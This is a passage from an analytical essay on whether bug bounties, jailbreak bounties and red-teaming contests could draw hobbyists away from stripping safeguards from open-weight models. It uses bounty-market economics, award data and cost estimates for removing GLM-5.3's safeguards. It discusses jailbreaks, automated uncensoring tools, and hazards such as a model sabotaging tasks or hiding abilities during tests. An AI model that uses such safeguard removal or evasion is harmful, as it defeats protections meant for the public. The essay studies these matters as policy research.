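Most producers earn nothing and run little legal risk, so to interest them, an offer of legal work would have to be more appealing than a hobby rather than pay more than crime. The best evidence on how skilled people respond to such offers comes from bug bounties, which pay outside researchers for reporting a flaw to the party that can fix it. Google has run a program since 2010 and keeps detailed records, so economists can see what happened when it changed its prices.

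### How companies price and pay bounties

A company starts by publishing a price list. Google's list sets a maximum reward for each type of flaw in each product tier, with the highest rewards for systems where an attack would do the most damage. Google's engineers check each report and a panel decides the payment, with bonuses or deductions for things like the report's quality. Many other companies use a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd, which connects them with researchers. Rewards tend to rise as a program ages, because people find the easy flaws early.

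Normally only the first person to report a flaw is paid. On Bugcrowd, later finders get points, which can lead to invitations to private programs with fewer competitors. *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (2022) reports that 30 to 40 percent of submissions are duplicates and that researchers may spend weeks on a flaw that somebody else reports first. The price can also change before researchers are paid. Lyons (2026), in *HackerOne takes an axe to its bug bounty rewards*, describes a researcher who reported a flaw in open-source software and was paid months later at a much lower rate, after HackerOne had cut the program's rewards for critical flaws by more than 75 percent.

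A large reward can therefore mean poor pay per hour. A researcher's expected hourly pay is

(V × F × B) / h

where V is the chance of finding a valid flaw, F the chance of being the first to report it, B the reward and h the hours spent looking. Suppose someone spends 200 hours on a difficult target with a $30,000 reward, a 5 percent chance of finding anything and a 65 percent chance of being first. The expected payment is $975, or just under $5 an hour. A $500 flaw that takes six hours, with a 60 percent chance of success and the same risk of a duplicate, pays $32.50 an hour. To average $50 an hour on the difficult target, the researcher would need about a 51 percent chance of finding the flaw.

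Average payouts are also modest. *The Simple Economics of an External Shock* (Zrahia, Gandal and colleagues, 2022) uses Bugcrowd's internal data. From March to May 2019, researchers made 21,157 submissions, of which 3,444 earned rewards averaging $989. That comes to $161 per submission, or about $16 an hour if each one took ten hours. Some programs award only points, which pulls the average down.

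Google paid over $17 million to more than 700 researchers in 2025, or roughly $24,000 each, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. That average excludes people who looked for bugs and earned nothing. *Making Markets for Information Security* (2022) concludes that such variable pay probably discourages some people from taking part, although the chance to learn and build a track record partly makes up for it.

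### Weak responses on HackerOne

Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, made the first academic estimate of how strongly bounty hunters respond to price. They modeled the number of valid reports each program received per month, using HackerOne data on over 50,000 such reports from August 2014 to January 2020. They estimated an elasticity between 0.1 and 0.2 for the median program, so a company that doubled its bounties could expect very roughly 10 to 20 percent more reports.

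In the main model, the coefficient on the logarithm of the bounty is 0.79, and the median program received four valid reports a month. Dividing 0.79 by 4 gives the estimated elasticity of about 0.20. A stricter version, which compares each program with itself over time, has a coefficient of 0.68 and gives an elasticity of 0.17.

Extra reports are expensive when supply responds this weakly. Doubling the median bounty of $367 would bring in about 0.55 more reports a month, but the company would also pay double for the four it was already getting. If every report earned the median bounty, each additional one would cost about $3,400.

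Comparing programs is hard because cause and effect can run both ways. For example, a program that receives many reports may take longer to resolve them, so slow resolution could be a result of popularity. Sridhar and Ng dealt with such problems using instrumental variables, which affect the supposed cause but have no other connection to the outcome. For resolution time, they used each program's figure from three months earlier, which the current month's reports can't have influenced. For competition from new programs, they used the number of publicly reported data breaches over the previous nine months, because news of breaches might push companies to start bounty programs.

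Sridhar and Ng had no instrument for the bounty itself, which their elasticity estimate depends on. A company might raise its rewards because reports are drying up, which would make high rewards look ineffective. The data also don't include severity. Serious flaws pay more and take longer to find, so a month with a few serious reports can combine high average pay with a low count. Sridhar and Ng think they probably underestimated the elasticity. Ng worked at HackerOne, which has a commercial interest in showing that companies with small budgets can benefit from bounties.

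Even so, a low elasticity is plausible for this group. The vast majority of HackerOne's researchers work part time, and 27 percent are full-time students. HackerOne's program managers told Sridhar and Ng that beginners care least about price because they want exposure, while the best researchers care more because they have other options. If so, the response to a higher price would depend on who can do the work, which roughly matches Google's data.

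### Google's 2024 price increase

In July 2024 Google raised the rewards in its main bounty program, which had barely changed since 2013. The maximum for Tier 0, the systems where a flaw could have global impact, went from $31,337 to $101,010. Rewards for Tier 3, the lowest, stayed the same. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after it. They report a total of 957 bugs from 487 researchers, although their monthly averages add up to 927 bugs. They counted each bug once and left out those from special grants and events.

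| Bugs | Per month before | Per month after | Change in bugs | Change in average pay | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | +37% | +177% | 0.206 (0.088 to 0.451) |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | +55% | +230% | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
| High merit (exceptional reports) | 1.5 | 4.7 | +211% | +157% | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |
| Tier 0 | 0.33 | 3.33 | +900% | about +124% | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |

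Across all bugs, average pay rose 177 percent, from $1,507 to $4,175, and the number of bugs rose 36.6 percent. Dividing 36.6 by 177 gives about 0.21, very close to the HackerOne estimate despite the different method.

The Tier 0 result looks very different, but it is based on few bugs. Reports rose 900 percent, from 0.33 to 3.33 bugs a month, and an elasticity of 7.24 implies that average pay for these bugs rose by about 124 percent. Those rates amount to only 6 bugs in the earlier 18 months and 20 in the later six. If researchers had happened to find 8 Tier 0 bugs in the earlier period, with the same change in pay, the elasticity would have been 5.2. If they had found 4, it would have been 11.3.

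The method of calculation also exaggerates the contrast, because a change from a tiny starting value is very large in percentage terms. Economists often avoid this by dividing each change by the average of the before and after values. Doing so here gives elasticities of about 2.1 for Tier 0 and 0.33 for all bugs, so the Tier 0 response is about six times as strong, rather than 35 times.

It isn't clear that researchers respond more strongly to higher prices for valuable bugs in general. The elasticity for bugs of high or critical severity was 0.24, about the same as for all bugs. A bug's tier depends on which system is under attack, and its severity on how bad the attack is. Google had raised its prices most for Tier 0 systems, and researchers evidently looked for bugs there.

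### How far to trust the Google estimates

Average pay is an imperfect measure of price because it also depends on which bugs people find. If a program pays for nine $1,000 bugs and one $10,000 bug, the average is $1,900. If it pays for eight $1,000 bugs and two $10,000 bugs, the average is $2,800, although no price has changed.

Something similar may have happened in two other Google programs that Wang and colleagues used for comparison, one for abuse of Google's services and one for open-source software. Their price lists hadn't changed, yet average pay per bug rose by 76 percent, from $1,783 to $3,142, while the number of bugs rose by 11 percent. Subtracting these changes from those in the main program gives a rough elasticity of 0.26, which is still low, so the comparison doesn't overturn the overall result.

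The shares that Wang and colleagues give imply that reports of Tier 3 bugs rose from about 6 a month to 10, even though Google hadn't raised their price. People drawn in by the larger rewards in other tiers may have also reported some lower-paying bugs, or something other than price may have increased reports.

One possible explanation for the increase in bugs is that Google split off a separate program for its cloud products in October 2024, and the announcement may have attracted attention. Cloud bugs had made up about 40 percent of the original program. When Wang and colleagues removed them, the increase in total bugs disappeared, but the increases in Tier 0 and high-merit bugs remained. A large grant in December also drew some top researchers away from the main program, which could have hidden an increase there.

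Wang and colleagues also tested whether the monthly count jumped in July 2024 by more than the existing trend would predict. For all bugs, the estimated jump was 10 a month (interval −8 to 28), so it could easily be zero. For Tier 0 bugs, it was 2.3 a month (p = 0.028). This is reasonable evidence that the higher price worked for the most valuable targets, provided nothing else changed then. The team knew of no major price changes at competing programs but couldn't check every competitor or the brokers who buy flaws privately.

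Six months is also a short period for measuring bugs that can take months to find, and the effect of a new price could build slowly or fade after an initial burst. Total bug counts stayed up in 2025, but Tier 0 finds tapered off. By then other companies had raised their rewards and AI tools had become popular, so the later figures are hard to interpret.

### Veterans and newcomers

The extra bugs could have come from existing participants working harder or from new people. Using records going back to 2018, Wang and colleagues classed anyone who had submitted a report before July 2024 as a veteran. Veterans increased their contribution of Tier 0 and high-merit bugs after the price change, but their share of all bugs didn't change much.

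When Google paid more for some kinds of bugs, researchers seem to have moved effort from elsewhere in the program. Tier 2 bugs fell from about 29 percent of the total to 14 percent, or from roughly 10 a month to 7. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a possible shift towards the better-paid targets, and it is a small example of diversion.

The number of newcomers each month hardly changed, but more of them were highly productive. They may have been more skilled than earlier newcomers, or similarly skilled but putting in more time. Wang and colleagues suggest that most participants are "incidental" researchers, who report a flaw they happen to notice and care little about the exact reward. A small group of professionals treats bounties as a major source of income and follows the prices closely.

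Like bug bounty researchers, producers of uncensored models include many one-time contributors and a few very active accounts. If they also respond to prices in the same way, higher pay for legal work would mostly attract a few very active people. But the professionals in Google's bug bounty program were already looking for paid work, and a prolific producer who runs an automated tool for free may not be.

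Wang and colleagues can't tell what the productive newcomers gave up to join. None of those with the highest overall bug counts had transferred from Google's other programs, but they might have left another company's bounty program, reduced their freelance work, or stopped selling flaws to a broker. Google got the same reports in each case, but only an end to broker sales would have reduced the supply of flaws to attackers.

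### What happened when other work disappeared

The Covid-19 pandemic provides evidence on the effect of opportunity cost, because many people lost their jobs while bounty programs did not raise their prices. Zrahia and colleagues compared March to May in each year from 2017 to 2021. Between 2019 and 2020, the number of active researchers on Bugcrowd rose by 72 percent, and submissions rose by 151 percent, to 53,098.

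The platform had already been growing fast. The number of active researchers had grown by 53 percent the year before, so the extra growth was modest. Growth in submissions jumped from 69 percent to 151 percent, which is much harder to attribute to the existing trend. People who joined in the spring of 2020 made 38 percent of that period's submissions.

This extra effort found few extra bugs because so many people were reporting the same ones. The number of unique flaws rose by 23 percent, about as much as the year before. Only 16 percent of valid reports earned a reward, down from 36 percent, and average pay per valid report fell by 66 percent to $122 (for programs that pay cash, it fell by 45 percent). Total payments fell from about $3.4 million to $3.2 million, and the average active researcher earned a little over half as much as in 2019.

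People were therefore doing more work for much less money, as they might if their alternatives had got worse. Data from the following year support this explanation. People who had joined in spring 2020 made 89 percent fewer submissions in spring 2021, when companies were hiring again, while earlier groups had cut back by 43 to 62 percent in their second year. But low pay would also have driven some people away, and Zrahia and colleagues had no records of who had lost or found a job.

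Lockdowns also gave students and people with secure jobs more free time. Submissions from Turkey rose sixteenfold, from 472 to 7,724, which unemployment alone can hardly explain.

A strong job market might similarly reduce uncensoring by giving people better uses for their time. But duplication doesn't discourage people who uncensor models in the same way, because a second uncensored copy of a popular model still gets downloads, while a second report of the same flaw earns nothing. Legal bounties don't seem to have provided work for everyone looking for it in 2020, since Kaspersky's count of dark web job posts also jumped that March.

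### When AI writes the reports

Wang and colleagues ended their main study in 2024 partly to avoid the effects of AI tools, which have since changed the market. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* reports that submissions to Bugcrowd more than quadrupled over three weeks in March 2026, and that most were false or low-quality. The project behind the data-transfer tool curl had already suspended its paid bounty in January. In April, according to Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026), HackerOne stopped taking submissions to the Internet Bug Bounty, whose rewards it later cut.

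Google had the same trouble, and in October 2026 it temporarily stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source program, one of the two comparison programs in the 2024 study. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, writes that invalid AI-generated reports had overwhelmed reviewers. Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, notes that Google had spent much of the year praising AI for making bug hunting more productive.

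Companies still want reports of difficult bugs. ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026) reports that Google raised its top Android reward while shifting payment towards quality and real-world impact.

The 2024 elasticities therefore measure how people responded when finding a bug took mostly human effort. Today a higher bounty could attract thousands of extra reports without taking many extra hours of human work, much as Heretic raised the number of uncensored models without necessarily increasing the labor behind them. A bounty can draw someone away from uncensoring models only if it takes time they would have spent on it, and someone whose AI agent does the bounty work still has that time.

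### How a bounty can make attackers work harder

*Hacking for good* gives one hint that criminal buyers compete with bounties. Financial companies received about 2.3 fewer valid reports a month than companies in the paper's catch-all category of other industries, a large gap when the median program gets four. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, had suggested that criminals can make more money from flaws in banks, so hackers have less reason to report them. But banks may also have better security and fewer flaws to find. The paper's text and tables are inconsistent on whether the gap is statistically significant.

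*Crowdsourcing from Hackers* develops a mathematical model of this competition. A company and a group of hackers race to find one flaw. Each participant's chance of finding it first is

own effort / (everyone's effort + difficulty)

Hackers differ in how much they could gain by misusing a flaw. Some could gain so little that they wouldn't look for it without a bounty. Others would attack if there were no bounty but will report the flaw if the reward is worth more to them than an attack. The paper calls this attack diversion. A third group still attacks because its members could gain more from an attack than the company will pay.

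Suppose, using invented numbers, that the company puts in 50 units of effort, two attackers put in 20 each, and the difficulty is 10. Each attacker has a 20 percent chance of finding the flaw first, so the chance of an attack is 40 percent. The company then offers a bounty that persuades one attacker to report the flaw instead. The company feels safer, so it cuts its effort to 20. The remaining attacker, still putting in 20 units, now has a 29 percent chance of finding the flaw first.

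In the model, better odds can lead the remaining attacker to increase their effort when few other hackers join and the bounty is not very high. If they increase it to 25 units, their chance rises to 33 percent. But the overall chance of an attack remains below the original 40 percent, and the paper proves that the bounty always improves security under its assumptions.

Real-world evidence for this benefit is thin. According to the paper, companies with bounty programs had nine major breaches in 2019 and eight during the Covid outbreak, while major breaches at other companies rose from 71 to 97. Companies that run bounties probably differ in other ways, including how much they spend on security.

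The model also assumes that a hacker must choose between reporting a flaw and misusing it, because the company fixes the flaw as soon as it finds out. Producers don't face that choice. They can report a weakness in an open-weight model and then publish an uncensored copy, because the developer can't repair the copies people have already downloaded. Attack diversion works much less well when people can take the reward and still publish uncensored models.

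### Work attracted and work withdrawn

These studies measure how much work people do for a bounty, and sometimes who does it, but none measures how much harmful work those people stop doing.

The missing figure is a cross-elasticity, which measures how the amount of one activity responds to the price of another. Here it would be

percentage change in uncensoring hours / percentage change in bounty pay

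A negative cross-elasticity means that better-paid bounties reduce uncensoring. In the introduction's example, a 20 percent raise for safety testing reduced uncensoring by 3 percent, so the cross-elasticity was -0.15. The ordinary elasticity of safety testing was 1.

The cross-elasticity depends on the elasticity of bounty hours (1 in the example), the share of new bounty hours that come out of uncensoring (30 percent), and the ratio of testing hours to uncensoring hours (500 to 1,000, or 0.5). Multiplying the three gives 0.15, with a minus sign because uncensoring falls. If none of the new hours came out of uncensoring, the cross-elasticity would be zero even with Google's Tier 0 elasticity of 7.24.

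Diversion can be expensive even when it works. If testing pay in the example rises from $50 to $60 an hour, the companies' monthly bill rises from $25,000 to $36,000. The extra $11,000 removes 30 hours of uncensoring, at about $367 per hour. With an elasticity of 0.2, closer to the overall estimates from HackerOne and Google, the same raise would attract only 20 more hours of testing and remove 6 hours of uncensoring, at over $1,000 per hour. The companies would also get useful testing, but a program meant purely for diversion would be poor value.

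Higher bounties could even increase the time people spend uncensoring models. Bug hunters say they care about learning, and someone who learns how models work for a bounty might use that knowledge to uncensor one. A new bounty also has no earlier price from which to calculate a percentage change, so a researcher couldn't calculate an elasticity and would have to measure the hours withdrawn from uncensoring per dollar of bounty instead.

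The closest evidence concerns movement between legal programs. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) found that launching new bounty programs reduced submissions to existing ones. Sridhar and Ng estimated a loss of 0.067 reports a month per new program, with a margin of error of about 0.16 either way, which is not statistically significant but doesn't rule out an effect. They did find a significant loss in a simpler analysis without instrumental variables.

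Within Google, however, only a handful of researchers moved between the main program and the two comparison programs, and the price increase didn't visibly change that number. Wang and colleagues think this is because the programs cover different software. If a tripled reward doesn't persuade people to switch between two Google programs, a general security bounty probably won't persuade many producers to give up editing models. A bounty for closely related work would have a better chance.

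Wang and colleagues say they know of no research on how readily people substitute one program for another, and call for studies of it. Measuring substitution between bounties and uncensoring would be harder. Researchers would need to follow the same people in both activities, which is difficult because many use pseudonyms and some may have several accounts. They would need records of hours worked, since automation has made the number of models a poor measure of effort. They would also need bounty pay to change independently of other things that affect uncensoring, such as a major model release. The cleanest way to do this would be to offer higher pay to randomly chosen producers.

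Public upload counts are too noisy to replace such a study. After Heretic's release, producers made about 338 original uncensored models per month, so a 3 percent fall would be about 10 models. Chance alone would typically move the monthly total by about 18, even if the average stayed constant.

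## Bounties for breaking AI safeguards

Jailbreaking is the paid work that most resembles uncensoring, and several AI companies offer bounties for successful attacks on their safeguards. But the companies designed these bounties to protect models that run on their own servers, so the bounties are poorly suited to people who edit downloaded models.

### What companies pay for

OpenAI's first bug bounty, in 2023, paid for ordinary security flaws but not for jailbreaks. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* quotes the company's explanation that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed." An engineer can repair a faulty login page, but a jailbreak exploits a tendency spread across billions of weights, and training the model to resist one jailbreak may leave many similar ones working.

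OpenAI made an exception for biology in July 2025, when its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited people with relevant experience to look for a universal jailbreak, one that works on a whole set of dangerous questions. A month later, *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) extended the offer to GPT-5. The first person to get answers to ten biology and chemistry questions with a single prompt, without setting off the moderation system, would get $25,000. The first team to do it with several prompts would get $10,000, and OpenAI could make smaller awards for partial success. Participants needed OpenAI's approval, and a nondisclosure agreement covered every prompt, answer and finding.

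In April 2026, OpenAI cut the number of questions from ten to five for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the $25,000 prize but no longer listed the $10,000 one. On July 9, OpenAI (2026) turned the program into an ongoing private one and raised the reward to $50,000. It is hard to tell whether the pay has improved relative to the difficulty, because there are fewer questions but the newer models may be better protected.

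OpenAI also has two public programs. Its Safety Bug Bounty excludes jailbreaks and mainly covers problems such as attackers hijacking a user's AI agent (OpenAI, 2026). The top reward is $7,500, according to the journalist Tom Quinn. Its other program pays up to $172,000, including bonuses, for ordinary security flaws (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). Google's program for its AI products also excludes jailbreaks, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* gives the maximum reward as $30,000, which presumably includes bonuses.

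In 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for jailbreaks, and in May 2025 it raised the maximum to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an unreleased set of classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen for dangerous content. In July 2026 it added a channel for reporting jailbreaks that get its Claude Fable 5 model to help with cyberattacks, but it did not announce any reward amounts.

| Program | Pays for | Top reward | Open to |
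|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology (July 2026) | Universal jailbreaks | $50,000 | Approved applicants |
| OpenAI, safety (March 2026) | Hijacked agents and other abuse | $7,500 | Public |
| OpenAI, security (November 2026) | Software flaws | $172,000 with bonuses | Public |
| Anthropic, weapons (May 2025) | Universal jailbreaks | $25,000 | Approved applicants |
| Anthropic, cyber (July 2026) | Jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Not announced | Security researchers |
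| Google, AI products (2025) | Security and abuse flaws | $20,000 before bonuses | Public |

Developers of the models that producers work on have offered much less. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, compared seven developers in July 2025. It found no jailbreak bounty at DeepSeek, xAI or Zhipu AI, and Meta paid only for privacy and security flaws. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 a year later. These policies may have changed since, but someone who wanted to be paid for breaking an open-weight model had few options.

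### How companies judge a jailbreak

Applicants can't be sure in advance what will count as a success. Anthropic has drafted a scale for rating the severity of cyber jailbreaks based on how far they take attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks they work on, how easily someone could turn them into an attack, and how easily others could find them. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new gets the lowest rating without being scored on the other factors.

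Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw from 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before anyone else would have rated as serious, but the same jailbreak would rate zero today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

On this scale, jailbreaks of hosted models are less serious when a good uncensored model is available. If anyone can download an altered GLM-5.3 that writes a certain kind of exploit, a jailbreak that gets Fable 5 to write it adds little to what attackers can already do. A company that tied its rewards to the scale would pay less for such jailbreaks as open-weight models improved. Anthropic hasn't announced that it ties its rewards to the scale.

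Companies and outsiders also disagree about particular cases. Kovacs describes a researcher who claimed to have broken Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic concluded that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. SecurityWeek reports that an outside bounty of more than 1,000 hours had found no universal jailbreak of the model. But 0DIN, an independent bounty program, says it already had 11 jailbreaks on file when one made the news. Both reports can be right, since a jailbreak that works on only one kind of request isn't universal. But someone who finds a narrow jailbreak may expect a reward and get nothing, and if they are under a nondisclosure agreement, they can't publish the evidence for others to judge.

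### Expected pay for a jailbreak

A researcher with a 2 percent chance of winning OpenAI's $50,000 reward after 100 hours of work would earn an expected $1,000, or $10 an hour. Each win would take an average of 5,000 hours, about two and a half years of full-time work. To average $50 an hour, the researcher would need a 10 percent chance of winning, or 20 percent under the old $25,000 reward.

Success at breaking safeguards depends heavily on skill. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) examines a ten-day contest in which 217 active players attacked AI systems. About 98 percent solved the introductory task, but only 34 percent solved the last one, which had several layers of defense. A universal jailbreak of a leading model is presumably even harder.

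The hypothetical figures below assume 100 hours of work and a partial award of $2,500:

| Researcher | Chance of $50,000 | Chance of a partial award | Hourly pay without partial awards | Hourly pay with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 0.1% | 2% | $0.50 | $1 |
| Experienced | 2% | 20% | $10 | $15 |
| Specialist | 15% | 40% | $75 | $85 |

Partial awards make little difference to the specialist. They raise the experienced researcher's expected earnings by half and the chance of earning anything at all from 2 percent to 22 percent, which may matter more to someone who can't afford to work 100 hours for nothing. But OpenAI makes these awards at its discretion and doesn't list amounts, so applicants can't plan around them. A published price for answering, say, three of the five questions would be more attractive at the same cost.

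The 2 percent figure is invented, and the available results barely narrow the range of plausible values. If every 100 hours of work had a 2 percent chance of success, 1,000 hours would produce no universal jailbreak 82 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent of the time if the chance were 10 percent. The failed 1,000 hours on Fable 5 are therefore consistent with both a very poor wage and a decent one.

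Even $10 an hour is more than most producers earn. But someone using an automated tool can finish an uncensored model of moderate size in an evening and show it to other people, whereas 100 hours of work on a bounty will probably produce nothing they can show.

### Participants and payouts

Companies publish very little about who takes part in their private programs or what they pay. Anthropic reports that 183 active participants took part in an early test of its classifiers, trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it over two months. That averages about 16 hours each, which is closer to a hobby than a job. The top reward was $15,000.

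Google had paid over $430,000 for reports of flaws in its AI products by the time it launched the new program, about two years after it began accepting such reports. That is a small fraction of what it pays each year across all its bounty programs.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, gives much lower figures for OpenAI's public safety program. It lists six rewarded reports and an average payout of $250 over the previous three months. If all six earned that much, OpenAI had paid $1,500 in total, though earlier awards may have been larger.

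These numbers may be unreliable, because other details in the post don't match OpenAI's announcement. The post dates the program to July 2025, but OpenAI announced it on March 25, 2026. The post also lists a requirement that every reported flaw be reproducible at least half the time, but OpenAI stated that rule only for hijacked agents. The post lists Anthropic's current maximum for jailbreaks as $35,000, which is plausible after earlier increases but may be unreliable for the same reason.

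Gray Swan, a company that tests models for AI developers, runs a platform called the Arena where people compete to break AI models. It published the winnings from a contest it held with the UK's AI Security Institute. The ten highest-ranked players earned between $2,555 and $9,262 each, about $53,700 in total. The average of $5,371 would pay for 107 hours at $50 an hour, but the number of hours these players spent is unknown.

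The prizes have since grown. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* on a $300,000 contest in October 2026, sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. The Arena's online community has about 15,000 members. An equal split of the prize money would give each $20, so the contest can only be a pastime for most of them.

### Why bounties suit released models badly

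A company that learns of a jailbreak in a hosted model can protect every user at once. It can adjust the classifiers that sit outside the model without retraining the model itself, which weakens OpenAI's old objection that such flaws have no direct fix. Anthropic, for example, made Fable 5's classifiers block more borderline requests than its earlier models' classifiers did.

Someone who downloads a model can leave all of that out, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company can't add protections after release. A report of a new weakness might improve the next model, but not the one already released.

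Developers also know already that people can remove the safeguards, so a bounty for doing it would tell them nothing new. It could easily make matters worse. If a developer paid $250 for each successful removal, and each one took half an hour of someone's attention using an automated tool, the work would pay $500 an hour. Hundreds of people would have a reason to learn how to do it, and they would keep the skill after the bounty closed.

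The developer could make claimants promise not to publish the altered model, but a claimant could break the promise under another name, and many others who made no promise could do the same work. To keep uncensored versions of a popular model off Hugging Face this way, the developer would have to pay everyone able to make them, including people attracted only by the payments.

Bounties on hosted models avoid these problems, but they call for different skills. Participants can't edit GPT-5.6's weights, so they have to find prompts that get past its safeguards. Skill at editing weights, or at running a tool that does it, gives no particular advantage. Such a bounty could still take up a producer's free time, but so could any other absorbing hobby.

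### The gpt-oss competition

On August 5, 2025, the day OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss, it opened a contest offering $500,000 to people who found new flaws in the smaller version. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the contest was for researchers, developers and hobbyists, and that the model could run on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory. Participants could test it at home without OpenAI's permission.

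*Red‑Teaming Challenge* (Sculley, Marks and Howard, 2025) offered ten prizes of $50,000. Each team had three weeks to submit up to five findings, with the prompts, the outputs and a way to reproduce them. The judges, who included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, scored each finding on how severe and widespread the harm could be, how new the finding was, how reliably they could reproduce it, and how much insight its method offered.

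Contestants could examine the model's weights but not retrain or alter them. This rule excluded the work producers do. A known weakness also scored zero for novelty, so contestants gained nothing by showing again that refusals can be removed. OpenAI wanted them to find unexpected hazards, such as a model that sabotages a task or hides its abilities during a test.

MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), an announcement from a German research center, reports that over 5,900 people and more than 600 teams participated. With ten prizes for about 600 submissions, the average entry had a 1.7 percent chance of winning and was worth about $833. A team that spent 100 hours would have earned an average of $8.33 an hour, split among its members. That is close to the $10 in the bounty example, though here the chance of winning is based on the actual numbers of prizes and submissions.

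Holistic AI, a company that sells AI governance software, won one of the ten prizes, so the winners weren't all hobbyists. A university team finished in the top 20. In *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, a participant who blogs as ndurner describes the "slim odds of winning" and says that fifteen teams presented their work at a closing workshop.

One of those projects shows why a developer might pay for such a contest anyway. The team examined the internals of gpt-oss, which outsiders can't do with a hosted model, to understand why their attack worked, and found that the same attack worked on OpenAI's o4-mini. OpenAI could use that finding to protect a service it controls. The findings came too late for gpt-oss itself, because the contest began on release day and people had already downloaded the weights.

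### Testing before release and paying for defenses

A bounty on an open-weight model makes more sense while the developer can still change the model. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI retrained the larger version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to see what an attacker might achieve. It concluded that even this model stayed below its threshold for high risk. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine of them.

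A developer could open that kind of test to approved outsiders, letting them retrain a copy of the model on the developer's servers without downloading it, and paying those who got the most dangerous abilities out of it. If the results were alarming, the developer could filter the training data further, delay the release or keep the weights private. Z.ai could have run such a test in the two weeks between launching GLM-5.3 and publishing its weights, though that is a short time to find and fix a serious problem.

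A producer's skills would be directly useful in this kind of test. But a participant who worked out the best way to strip the model before release could use that method on release day, which might give the public a better uncensored copy sooner. That risk is reasonable if the test can stop a dangerous release, but not if the developer intends to publish regardless.

Developers could also pay for defenses. Removing GLM-5.3's safeguards cost an estimated $1,200 to $4,400 in computing. A training method that made removal ten times as expensive would raise that to between $12,000 and $44,000, too much for most hobbyists but not for a company or a criminal group with money. A contest could invite some teams to protect a model and others to attack it with a fixed computing budget, and pay the defenders according to how long their protection lasted. Producers would make good attackers, and they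 could safely publish their results if the test model were small and weak. But a defense that survives every attack in a contest can still fail against the first new method afterwards, so developers would have to pay out the prize money slowly.

### Whether hobbyists can take part

OpenAI's biology program asks applicants for their name, affiliation and experience. Many producers use pseudonyms, and some may have no affiliation to give. Producers might also reasonably worry about what else OpenAI would do with the information. OpenAI doesn't publish how many people apply or how many it accepts.

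Several of the jailbreakers whom Inie and colleagues interviewed enjoyed the attention their attacks got online. A nondisclosure agreement also rules out that reward and makes the work less useful for impressing employers. Someone who wanted to show the public that AI companies can't control their models would have even less reason to sign.

OpenAI has good reasons for both restrictions. A successful entry in a biology program may contain dangerous information, and publishing the prompt would help others get it. Programs that let anyone submit have struggled with large numbers of worthless AI-written reports.

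Credentials are a poor guide to ability, though. According to Kahn, nobody did better on the first version of the Arena than a Melbourne lawyer with a knack for fooling models, who might have had little relevant experience to list on a job application. Several of the top players in the contest with the AI Security Institute competed under names such as P1njec70r, so an open contest can evidently attract and pay people who prefer not to use their real names.

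This route may be getting narrower. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that attacking AI agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did, and that fewer people are now able and willing to do it. He still thinks an undergraduate from a nontechnical field could become competent without years of experience, but he has a reason to be encouraging because Gray Swan needs a steady supply of participants. Its new Arena offers beginner exercises, certificates, and invitations to paid testing for the best performers, so a hobbyist could gain some experience to list on an application.

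Vetting is probably most effective at excluding casual producers, since someone who has run Heretic once has little to show a selection panel. The few people who can uncensor the largest models could qualify more easily because they have technical experience. For them, the bigger obstacles are likely to be the secrecy, the uncertain pay and, in some cases, an unwillingness to help AI companies build stronger restrictions.

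## Hiring, grants and diversion programs

People who test models for bounties can still uncensor models in their spare time. A full-time job takes up about 40 hours a week and pays a salary whether or not the work succeeds. It also provides a résumé title and colleagues with shared interests, so it can replace some of the companionship and status that a hobby provides.

An AI company could also restrict outside work and fire employees who publish uncensored models. If an employee would lose $30,000 by being fired and sees a 1 percent chance of getting caught for each model, the expected loss is $300 per model, 12 times the $25 worth of effort that a small model might take. But such restrictions may be hard to enforce in some places, and the company may never connect an employee with a pseudonymous account.

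Hiring someone full-time for a year at $50 an hour costs a company $104,000. If the recruit used to spend 25 hours a month uncensoring models and stops completely, the company has paid about $347 for each of the 300 hours prevented. That is close to the $367 in the bounty example, but the company also gets 2,080 hours of work. If the recruit already had a programming job, they would have spent most of those hours working for their old employer, and their spare time may hardly change.

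### Who can't take the job

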